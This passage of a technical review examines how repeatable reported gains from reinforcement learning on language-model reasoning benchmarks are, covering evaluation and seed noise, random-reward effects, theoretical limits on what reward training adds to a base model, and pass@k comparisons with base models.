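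That smaller figure applies to retakes of the same 30 problems. It is a poor guide to how the model would do on another 30 of the same kind, because the new set might contain more or fewer problems it can solve. In the example, the uncertainty about its performance on such problems would remain about 7 points however many times it retook the original set. Much of this uncertainty cancels when two models take the same test, since a hard set lowers both scores. But retakes can't show whether training has improved a model only on those particular problems.

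### Re-scoring released models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation noise on nine openly released models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model 20 times on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems from another competition) and MATH500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH), changing only the evaluation seed between runs. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and up to 13 on AMC.

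Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in their text, but those in their results table run from 0 to 9, so the larger numbers are probably differences between the best and worst runs. R1-Distill-1.5B, the smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The coin-toss formula, which treats all problems as equally hard, would give 8.3, so some problems seem to be much easier for this model than others. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

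Scores also depend on the test settings. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points, and cutting off long answers or leaving out a model's usual prompt format lowered them. When the team ran the same models on five computer clusters, one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens a model picks, and therefore the rest of a long solution. Some of this variation may be leftover seed noise, though. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points, the five scores would typically span 4 or 5 points by chance.

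Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely token, doesn't remove the noise either. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran various combinations of models, prompting strategies and tasks 30 times each. For the combinations they checked, scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the best strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of paired runs, so a researcher who ran each strategy once would have ranked them wrongly almost a quarter of the time.

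Hochlehnert and colleagues re-scored a range of published models on the same hardware and software, using ten seeds for the small competitions and three for larger tests. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Training | Starting model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | RL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% |
| STILL-3 | RL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 34.7% | 22.3% → 24.0% |
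| FastCuRL | RL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | RL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| Light-R1 | RL | R1-Distill-7B | 52.3% → 53.0% | 39.0% → 41.0% |
| LIMR | RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% |
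| s1.1 | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% → 19.0% | 7.3% → 21.0% |
| OpenThinker | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% |
| OpenThinker2 | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% → 53.0% | 7.3% → 41.0% |

The RL models built on R1-Distill-1.5B did worst. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain from any of the three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. They found none from STILL-3 or Light-R1 either, and judged that only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks. The two L1 models failed to beat the starting model, but their developers had trained them to give shorter answers rather than better ones.

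That verdict may be slightly too harsh, because "small gains" describes the results better than "no gains". The paper's main figure compares the re-scored models with the spread of single runs of R1-Distill-1.5B, and the gains all fall inside that spread. That is a fair check on a claim based on one run, but an average of ten runs varies much less. Based on the means and standard deviations in the results table, STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024 (standard error about 2.3), and FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025 (standard error about 2.0). Among so many comparisons, one or two gains like these could be due to chance.

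RL did much more for models that had not already learned from R1. Every RL model that started from a Qwen2.5-Math base improved significantly on the larger tests. Oat-Zero, for instance, raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500. Most of these models still scored below Alibaba's post-trained versions on that test, though Open Reasoner Zero beat Alibaba's version on five of the six benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues take the lower scores as a point in favour of instruction tuning, but Alibaba used both SFT and RL to make its versions, so the comparison doesn't separate the two methods.

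### The drop on AIME 2025

Several RL gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but lost a point on AIME 2025, and Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. It could mean that developers picked the settings and checkpoints that did best on AIME 2024, or that the 2024 problems were already in the base model's training data. Alternatively, the 2025 problems may simply have been harder for these models. R1-Distill-7B, with no RL, also fell from 52.3% to 39.0%, and a model that starts at 8.7% on AIME 2025 may solve too few problems for a modest improvement to show.

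The SFT gains were steadier. All the SFT models in the table kept most or all of their improvement on AIME 2025, and s1.1 gained more there than on AIME 2024. OpenThinker2 was a partial exception. It scored far higher than its predecessor, OpenThinker, on both AIME tests but lower on MATH500 (81.6% versus 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9% versus 55.6%). Its developers had not published results on those two benchmarks, so they may have chosen their data to suit the benchmarks they did report.

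The SFT models in the table learned from solutions by much stronger models, mainly R1, whereas the weakest RL results came from models that had already learned from R1 and then had only their own attempts to improve on. The comparison therefore does not show that SFT is inherently more repeatable than RL. It does agree with DeepSeek's own test on Qwen2.5-32B, where distillation beat RL.

### Training the same model again

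Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show whether a second training run would have given the same result. Three papers from 2026 give some idea, but their estimates of training noise differ by a factor of almost ten.

The largest estimate of variation between seeds comes from SFT. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 59,000 worked solutions to make it reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Sampling at test time can't explain this spread, because the model always chose the most likely token.

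An error bar for a 1,000-question test would normally be about ±3.4 points. This accounts for chance in which questions the test contains, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos judge the training noise to be roughly twice as large. They had spent weeks comparing data mixtures using single runs, and the repeat runs overturned five conclusions they had written down. At this level of noise, confirming a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

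Much of the spread comes from the 68.7% run, in which the model left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. So the seed may have affected how the model presented its answers more than how well it reasoned. Three runs are also too few to estimate the noise precisely, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. There was no accuracy gain to repeat, since the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5% and the original model scored 77.2%. The intended change, reasoning in Greek, did appear in all three runs, and the original model had not done this once in 1,000 attempts.

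RL on programming problems gave far more consistent results. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters under three versions of the reward, which differed in the size of the unit-test inputs, and ran each version with three seeds. On LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points or less for the larger model and 0.7 to 1.0 for the smaller one. Under two of the reward versions, the larger model finished at 61.7% and 61.6%. The kinds of mistake varied more than the overall score. The share of hard problems that failed because of a wrong answer or a crash had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points.

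Zheng and colleagues averaged ten attempts per problem, which removed most of the evaluation noise. All runs of a given model size started from the same SFT model, so the figures cover only the RL stage. They don't show how large the gain was, because the seed comparison includes no score from before RL. One run of the larger model took 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, which helps explain why few groups repeat their training.

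Raoof and colleagues repeated the most successful of their eight agent-training runs twice, using the same set of training tasks but making small changes to the learning rate or to the step at which they saved the model. The original run had raised the average over three benchmarks from 15.1% to 21.7%, and the repeats reached 21.2% and 19.7%. All three runs improved the average by at least 4.6 points, and their results differed by at most 2.0 points. This makes it less likely that the best of the eight runs succeeded only by chance.

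Scores on individual benchmarks were less stable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three runs scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%, against 6.7% for the SFT model, so the second run gained only 1.9 points. When the team tested the same finished model twice, most scores moved by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but on a finance benchmark with only 50 tasks the difference was about 11 points.

Comparing results task by task gives stronger evidence than comparing two averages. On 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, RL turned 18 failures into successes and one success into a failure. If RL had made no difference, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in ten thousand.

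Repeat runs reproduced the early gain, but more training with these settings would have destroyed it. Later in the main run, the average reward fell from a peak of about 0.51 to about 0.13, as the model wrote ever longer reasoning and ran out of time on roughly 80% of its attempts. Raoof and colleagues used a version of the model saved before this collapse.

These studies suggest that training noise is often small compared with the large gains in published recipes. This does not hold for a difference of 1 or 2 points between two recipes, or for any result from a recipe that sometimes fails outright. None of the studies repeated a run on the scale of R1-Zero.

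### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL gains depend on rewarding correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

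Their explanation is that training strengthened a useful habit the Qwen model already had. Before training, the model reasoned by writing out Python code, without running it, in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were more often correct. After training with random rewards, it did so more than 90% of the time.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which keeps the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability from cancelling out. Most programs apply clipping token by token, ignoring pushes that would take a token more than 20% above or below its old probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't become 20% likelier, so clipping removes only downward pushes on it, and on balance its probability rises. Random rewards therefore make a model do more of what it already tends to do, and this particular model's tendencies worked well on mathematics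 problems.

Poor measurement of the starting model probably also explains part of the gain. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 49% on MATH-500 before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.3% from the same weights with settings tuned to the model. So about 15 of the 21 points gained from random rewards were available without any training, and the same adjustment reduces the gain from correct rewards from 29 points to about 14.

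Memorised test problems are another possible cause. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems published after its release. The model had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in pre-training. Memorisation raises the score before training as well as after, so it can inflate a *gain* only if training makes the memorised answers easier to retrieve. Wu and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, but random or wrong rewards did not.

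Clay and colleagues found in 2026 that random rewards helped when the training prompts covered a narrow range of tasks and did harm when the range was broad. This fits the clipping explanation. Strengthening a model's most common habit raises the score when that habit suits nearly every prompt, but the habit will often be wrong when the prompts cover many kinds of task.

A random reward doesn't always help, even on a Qwen model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote down their predictions, then trained their Greek model further with RL, using real rewards and, separately, random ones for comparison. Real rewards cut the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards hardly changed it. The improvement clearly came from the real rewards, though the model mainly learned to follow a format.

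The random-reward results weaken the evidence from many 2025 papers that tested new RL methods on Qwen2.5-Math models and MATH-500. Almost any reward produces a gain in that setting, so a gain there is highly repeatable but is poor evidence that a particular reward or algorithm works. Correct rewards still gave the largest gain on Qwen, and only they worked reliably on the fresh arithmetic problems, so the results don't show that rewards are unimportant in general.

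### What to ask of a reported gain

The checks that follow from this evidence vary a great deal in cost, and the cheapest would already have exposed many of the weak results:

1. **Test the starting model properly.** It should have the same hardware, software and answer length as the trained model, and whatever prompt and temperature suit it best.
2. **Repeat the test.** A 30-problem benchmark needs at least ten runs of each model. Publishing the results for each problem lets readers compare the models problem by problem.
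3. **Use new problems.** Ideally, someone wrote them after the base model's training data was collected, and the developers looked at the results only once the recipe was final.
4. **Train with a random reward.** This applies to RL, and only the gain beyond the random version counts as evidence for the reward.
5. **Try a second model family.** The gains from random rewards mostly failed to carry over from Qwen.
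6. **Train again with new seeds.** Three runs can reveal an unstable recipe but give only a rough estimate of the noise. The developers should report all of them, including the failures.

These checks do not rule out reward gaming, and few published gains have been tested with all of them. DeepScaleR kept its gain in an independent re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, including on AIME 2025, but they did not repeat its training. Raoof and colleagues repeated their training and held back five benchmarks until the end, but they used only Qwen3 models and reported no run with random rewards.

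## Theory of what reward training can add to a base model

Repeat runs can show that a gain recurs, but they reveal little about how much further the same training could improve a model. One theoretical answer comes from the reweighting formula given earlier, which describes the model that RLVR would produce if training reached its exact optimum. That model could be far more reliable than its base model, but it would never produce an answer that the base model could not. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways, some of which matter a great deal.

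### The reweighting formula

The formula follows from the RLVR objective. For a single prompt, where the base model gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

At the optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another can't improve the total. So the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta$, must have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

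$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With rewards of 1 and 0, every correct response gains the same factor over every wrong one, which is why ideal training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$.

The correct solutions keep their relative frequencies, so ideal training would not make an elegant proof more likely relative to a clumsy one. Anyone with the checker could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the base model, keeping every correct response and keeping each wrong one with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$.

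Setting $\beta$ to about 0.217 makes the factor 100. A success rate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, then rises to odds of 100 to 19, which is a success rate of 84%. The table gives other cases and the chance of at least one success in 1,024 rollouts.

| Success rate of the base model | Success rate at the ideal optimum | Chance of a success in 1,024 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 64% |
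| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Finding a rare success

The last column matters because training relies on samples, not the true probabilities. A one-in-a-million solution would take about 700,000 rollouts to have an even chance of appearing once. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) notes that GRPO and PPO make no progress until a sampled response succeeds. *MInTRL* (2026), a paper on adding outside corrections to RL, says that training with a limited number of rollouts behaves as though the reward did not exist for responses too rare to be sampled.

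A solution can be this rare even when every step is ordinary. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes all 20 about once in a million attempts.

In GRPO, finding successes is a tighter limit than the penalty. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which enlarges the reward for success when successes are rare. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the ideal policy after each round and found that it multiplies the reference model's odds by

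$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the success rate in the previous round and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is never more than one half, a $\beta$ that gives a factor of 100 in the plain formula gives at least about 10,000 here. At a success rate of 5%, the factor exceeds a billion. One ideal round would make even a one-in-a-million solution nearly certain, but only if the algorithm knew the true success rate. A real group of 16 failures gives an estimate of zero and no update.

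Mroueh also proves that if the success rate settles over repeated rounds, it settles above the starting rate. A starting rate of exactly zero, however, stays at zero. In a small test, GRPO raised a half-billion-parameter Qwen model from 21% to 37.5% on GSM8K's test questions, and success rates hardly moved on the examined questions that began at zero. On average, success rates moved towards the predicted values but did not reach them. The test supports the theory only loosely, because the analysis leaves out clipping and treats each question separately, whereas the model could improve on test questions only through what it learned from other questions.

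### The coverage principle

If RL depends on the base model's rare successes, a developer would like to know how many of them pre-training leaves behind. The usual measure of pre-training, the average loss on the next token, turns out to be a poor guide. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure they call the coverage profile. For responses $y$ drawn from a source $\pi_D$, such as the pre-training data, and a model $\hat\pi$, it is

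$$\text{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the source's responses that the model gives at least $N$ times less often than the source does. A low value is good, despite the name. If the source gives a certain proof half the time and the model gives it once in a thousand attempts, the ratio is 500, so the proof counts as missed at $N = 100$ but not at $N = 1{,}000$.

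Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage of a policy that solves the task is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed. This method draws $N$ responses and keeps the best. For RL, they say only that experiments suggest current methods fail without coverage, and that the minimal conditions under which RL works are unknown.

The average loss is misleading because a few badly missed responses can dominate it. Suppose a response has a true probability of one in 10,000 and never appears in the training data. A model that matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, which makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite even though the model has missed only one response in 10,000. The divergence also adds up over tokens, so it tends to grow with response length. Taken literally, it would imply that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length.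 Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training improves coverage faster than this, and their bound does not explicitly depend on length. In their graph-search experiments, the divergence grew in proportion to problem length while coverage stayed about the same.

In the same experiments, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best one to sample from. This is one reason an RL recipe might work on one base model and fail on another with a similar loss. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing between checkpoints with a tournament, which picks the one that misses the fewest responses that the other checkpoints make likely.

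Their results assume that the pre-training data already contain successful responses to the task with a reasonable probability. The principle therefore helps explain why RL has so much to amplify in mathematics and code, which web text covers well, but it gives no reason to expect the same on tasks missing from the data.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how expensive the search for successes can become. They study a much simpler model than a real one:

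- The features, meaning the model's internal description of the text so far, stay fixed, and training adjusts only the final layer that turns them into token probabilities.
- Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is $N$ tokens long, with $k$ possible tokens at each position. The reward is 1 for reproducing the whole response and 0 for anything else.
- Some setting of the final layer scores every correct next token above each alternative by at least a margin $\gamma$. A perfect solution therefore exists, and the difficulty lies in finding it.

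They prove an encouraging result for prompts where the base model gives the correct response with probability $\alpha$. A form of policy gradient (the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO) can raise that probability to $1-\epsilon$ using roughly $(1/\alpha + 1/\epsilon)/\gamma^2$ checks of a response. A one-in-a-million solution then takes on the order of a million checks, multiplied by $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. No other method could do much better under the same assumptions.

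The barrier concerns the prompts where the base model does worst. Suppose all prompts are ranked by the probability that the base model gives to the correct response, and $Q(\epsilon)$ is the cutoff for the lowest fraction $\epsilon$ of them. A learner may need about $1/Q(\epsilon)$ checks to bring the overall error below $\epsilon$. If the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random on a tenth of the prompts, getting the error below 10% can take on the order of $k^N$ checks, where $k$ is the number of possible tokens and $N$ is the response length. With 32 possible tokens and responses of 128 tokens, that is more than $10^{192}$ checks.

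The result covers every method that learns only from a base model and outcome rewards, and better pre-training doesn't avoid this limit. If there are too few labelled examples to reach an error of $\epsilon$ directly, any pre-training method can produce a base model that does no better than guessing on a share $\epsilon$ of prompts. This is a worst-case theorem, so it shows that each method fails on some task of this kind, but not that mathematics or programming is such a task.

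Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrate the barrier with a synthetic task of that size. Its prompts fall into 32 clusters, and on four of them the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. After 4,000 steps of training with outcome rewards, those four were still at zero. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH-500, drawing 64 answers per problem. Post-training raised the success rate over most of the range, but both models had some problems they never solved. This is only weak support for the barrier, since 64 attempts would usually miss a solution with a probability of one in a thousand.

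### The free-energy account

The barrier applies to outcome rewards, which might suggest that RL can only elicit while SFT can create. Li and Liu, who hold that neither label settles the matter, write both methods as the minimisation of one quantity, modelled on free energy in physics:

$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[E(y)] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Responses that training favours have low energy $E(y)$. For RL, the energy is minus the reward, and minimising $F$ gives the reweighting formula again. For SFT, working backwards from the distribution of example answers $p_{\text{demo}}$ gives $E(y) = -\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. Both methods therefore reweight the base model, so the test of accessible support applies to both.

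The SFT half of this account is true by construction. One can derive an energy from almost any target distribution, so the formula can't be used to predict what SFT will do. The account is more useful for designing fair comparisons. If RL beats SFT trained on ordinary demonstrations, the advantage may come from the checker rather than the algorithm. Li and Liu therefore recommend comparing RL with SFT trained on answers that a checker has selected.

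Their account also explains why a sudden jump in a benchmark score is poor evidence that training created a new capability. Suppose the base model gives a correct response with probability 0.1% and a common wrong one with probability 50%. The correct response becomes the more likely of the two when $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 500, or when $\beta$ falls below about 0.16. A small change in the penalty can therefore change which answer the model usually gives, even though the base model could already produce both.

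Li and Liu credit new behaviour to search and tools rather than to RL. This distinction is partly a matter of labelling, because developers who use RL on agents normally use search and tools as well.

### Where the argument breaks down

A probability of one in a million rises only to about one in ten thousand when the penalty is fairly strong, but this doesn't hold for weaker penalties. As $\beta$ shrinks, the factor grows without limit, and the optimum approaches the distribution you get by sampling from the base model until it succeeds. DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001 for R1-Zero is practically at that limit. Since almost no text has a probability of exactly zero, the formula then rules out very little, though training still has to sample a success.

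Training in stages can have the same effect. Each time DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest weights, the factor could apply again. If each stage multiplied the odds of a one-in-a-million solution by 100, its probability would reach 50% after three stages and 99% after four. Finding it in the first stage would still take a huge number of rollouts.

Training in stages helps more when later stages use harder problems. Learning to solve short problems changes how a model samples on long ones, so its chance of solving them is no longer that of the original base model. The barrier theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes all prompts come from one fixed distribution.

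The derivation of the formula also treats the model's probabilities for each prompt as independent, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. If training on other problems raised the chance of success on each of the 20 steps in the earlier example from 50% to 95%, the chance of completing all 20 would rise from one in a million to 36%. When problems share steps, a model can therefore learn to solve one of them without ever sampling a correct solution to it during training.

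Shared weights don't refute the barrier theorem, though, because the theorem's model has them too. The theorem allows for tasks in which progress on easy prompts helps little with hard ones. In the synthetic experiment, the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, so much of what the model learned on one cluster did not apply to another. The theorem also assumes that the features are fixed. Real RL can change them, but nobody has shown whether this removes the barrier.

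Whether real problems share enough is an empirical question. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution before RL starts, and how well it performs each component skill when given the rest of the solution. A model that has the skills but rarely combines them may learn to do so under RL. In Qu's tests on small models, though, some that could perform every component reliably failed to improve when their rollouts never included a complete solution. A modest amount of SFT on combined tasks was enough to get RL working.

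Partial credit can make a correct response much easier to find. A combination lock with $N$ dials of $k$ positions has $k^N$ settings, but if each dial clicks when it is right, a thief needs at most $N \times k$ tries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove the equivalent for a reward that checks the response after every token. In the worst case, the number of checks grows with $Nk$, which is 4,096 for their synthetic task, instead of $k^N$, because the base model only has to find the next correct token after a correct start. Training with this reward also raised the average probability of success on the four clusters where outcome rewards had left it at zero. The proof assumes a checker that never misjudges an unfinished response, which is hard to build for real problems. Experiments on constructed tasks give a better idea of how much imperfect partial credit helps.

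A reward for novelty can also provide a signal when every rollout fails. Tuyls and colleagues add a bonus for responses whose internal representations differ from those of the other rollouts in the group. The bonus can differ between responses even when all of them are wrong, so it can push the model towards untried approaches. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as its GRPO-trained counterpart in 256. This shows that its attempts were more varied, but the base model may have been able to reach the same solutions.

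### Why outside examples escape the bound

The barrier is measured by the number of times a learner must check whether a response is correct. Each check gives at most one bit of information, and usually far less when nearly every response fails. A worked example gives the whole correct response at once, which is up to 640 bits in the synthetic task, where a response has 128 tokens with 32 choices for each.

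Under the same assumptions, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that supervised training needs roughly $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon)$ labelled examples to reach an error of $\epsilon$, almost regardless of response length. Supervised training can learn responses that the model initially gives a tiny probability, because the SFT loss is largest on those. They also point out that once an outcome-reward learner has found the correct response by search, its update is the same as the supervised one, so in their model RL amounts to SFT on answers the learner found itself. Consistent with this, DeepSeek recovered nearly all of RL's gain on AIME 2024 by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on solutions that RL had found.

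SFT on the model's own filtered answers is still limited to answers the model can sample. The examples have to come from a person or model that can already solve the problem.

*MInTRL* inserts a few outside corrections into the model's own rollouts, which can supply the first success that RL needs. Each correction can also make the rollout less likely under the model being trained, and after too many corrections the proof no longer guarantees that RL can learn from the rollout.

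## Comparing trained models with many attempts by their base models

To test whether RL elicits existing abilities or creates new ones, researchers can give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether it eventually solves everything the trained model solves. Published comparisons support either conclusion, depending on the task, the training and how strictly the researchers judge an answer.

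### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other groups had already trained these models with RL, starting from the base models without SFT. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to the competition problems of AIME 2024.

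The team sampled from all the models at a temperature of 0.6, usually with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition benchmarks. Base and trained models got the same prompt, which contained no worked examples. Base models usually do better with examples, so leaving them out made the single-attempt gain from RL look larger and made it harder for the base models to catch up.

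With one attempt, the RL-trained models scored higher than their base models. As the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models' pass@k scores overtook theirs on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern, though the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

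Comparing which problems each model solved helps explain the curves. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. This is weak evidence by itself, because if training were equally likely to gain or lose a problem, all four changes would be losses one time in sixteen. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, only the base model solved four, and only the trained model solved one. The main evidence is that the same pattern appears across many models and benchmarks.

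The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In their talk slides, Yue and colleagues also report the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, an RL-trained model from the French company Mistral that was close to the frontier in mid-2025.

### How the average can rise while coverage falls

In a hypothetical benchmark with two problems, the base model solves problem A with probability 0.1 and problem B with probability 0.01. Training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.

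| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.96 |
| After RL | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Training raises single-attempt accuracy eightfold. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can never score above one half. The base model scores higher from 18 attempts onward.

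The curves cross only because training lowered the chance of success on B. Ideal training under the reweighting formula would raise the chance of success on both problems, so pass@k could not fall at any $k$. The crossing is therefore a loss caused by real training. It is separate from the ceiling that the formula describes, because a trained model could stay entirely within its base model's reach without losing anything.

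The loss might occur because most updates come from problem A. With eight rollouts per question, a group for A contains a success about 57% of the time, compared with only 8% for problem B. The updates from A change weights that the model also uses for B. If they favour an approach that works on A but not on B, the rare successes on B can disappear before training has reinforced them.

Reduced variety explains only part of the gap in pass@k between the trained and base models. RL made the models' outputs more uniform at the same temperature, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

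### Six algorithms and longer training

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms to see whether a better one would avoid the loss. They trained on 2,000 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and tested on 821 others from that collection and on MATH500. They also extended the GRPO run to three times its original length.

| Training | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
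|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

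All six algorithms give roughly the same gain, which suggests that the gain is repeatable across algorithms. In these shorter runs, the trained models also lose hardly any ground to the base model at $k = 256$. Three of the six algorithms match or slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six beat it on MATH500. It is therefore too strong to say that base models overtake trained ones in these results, since the curves mostly just meet.

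The loss appears with more training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4 points, while pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points on the test problems and by 16.4 on the training problems. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so the model was probably fitting those problems more than it was learning mathematics. Longer training on a small fixed set seems a poor way to extend a gain.

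Sampling 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 slightly improved pass@$k$ at high $k$, even though that run stopped early. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 a good deal. This is odd because the penalty should keep the model closer to its base.

All of these models still answered far fewer problems correctly in one attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues measure this gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. On the Omni-MATH test problems, it was 41 to 45 points after the six standard runs. So even if RL can only make existing successes reliable, it could still have raised pass@1 a lot on this test, provided that the base model's rare correct answers were real solutions.

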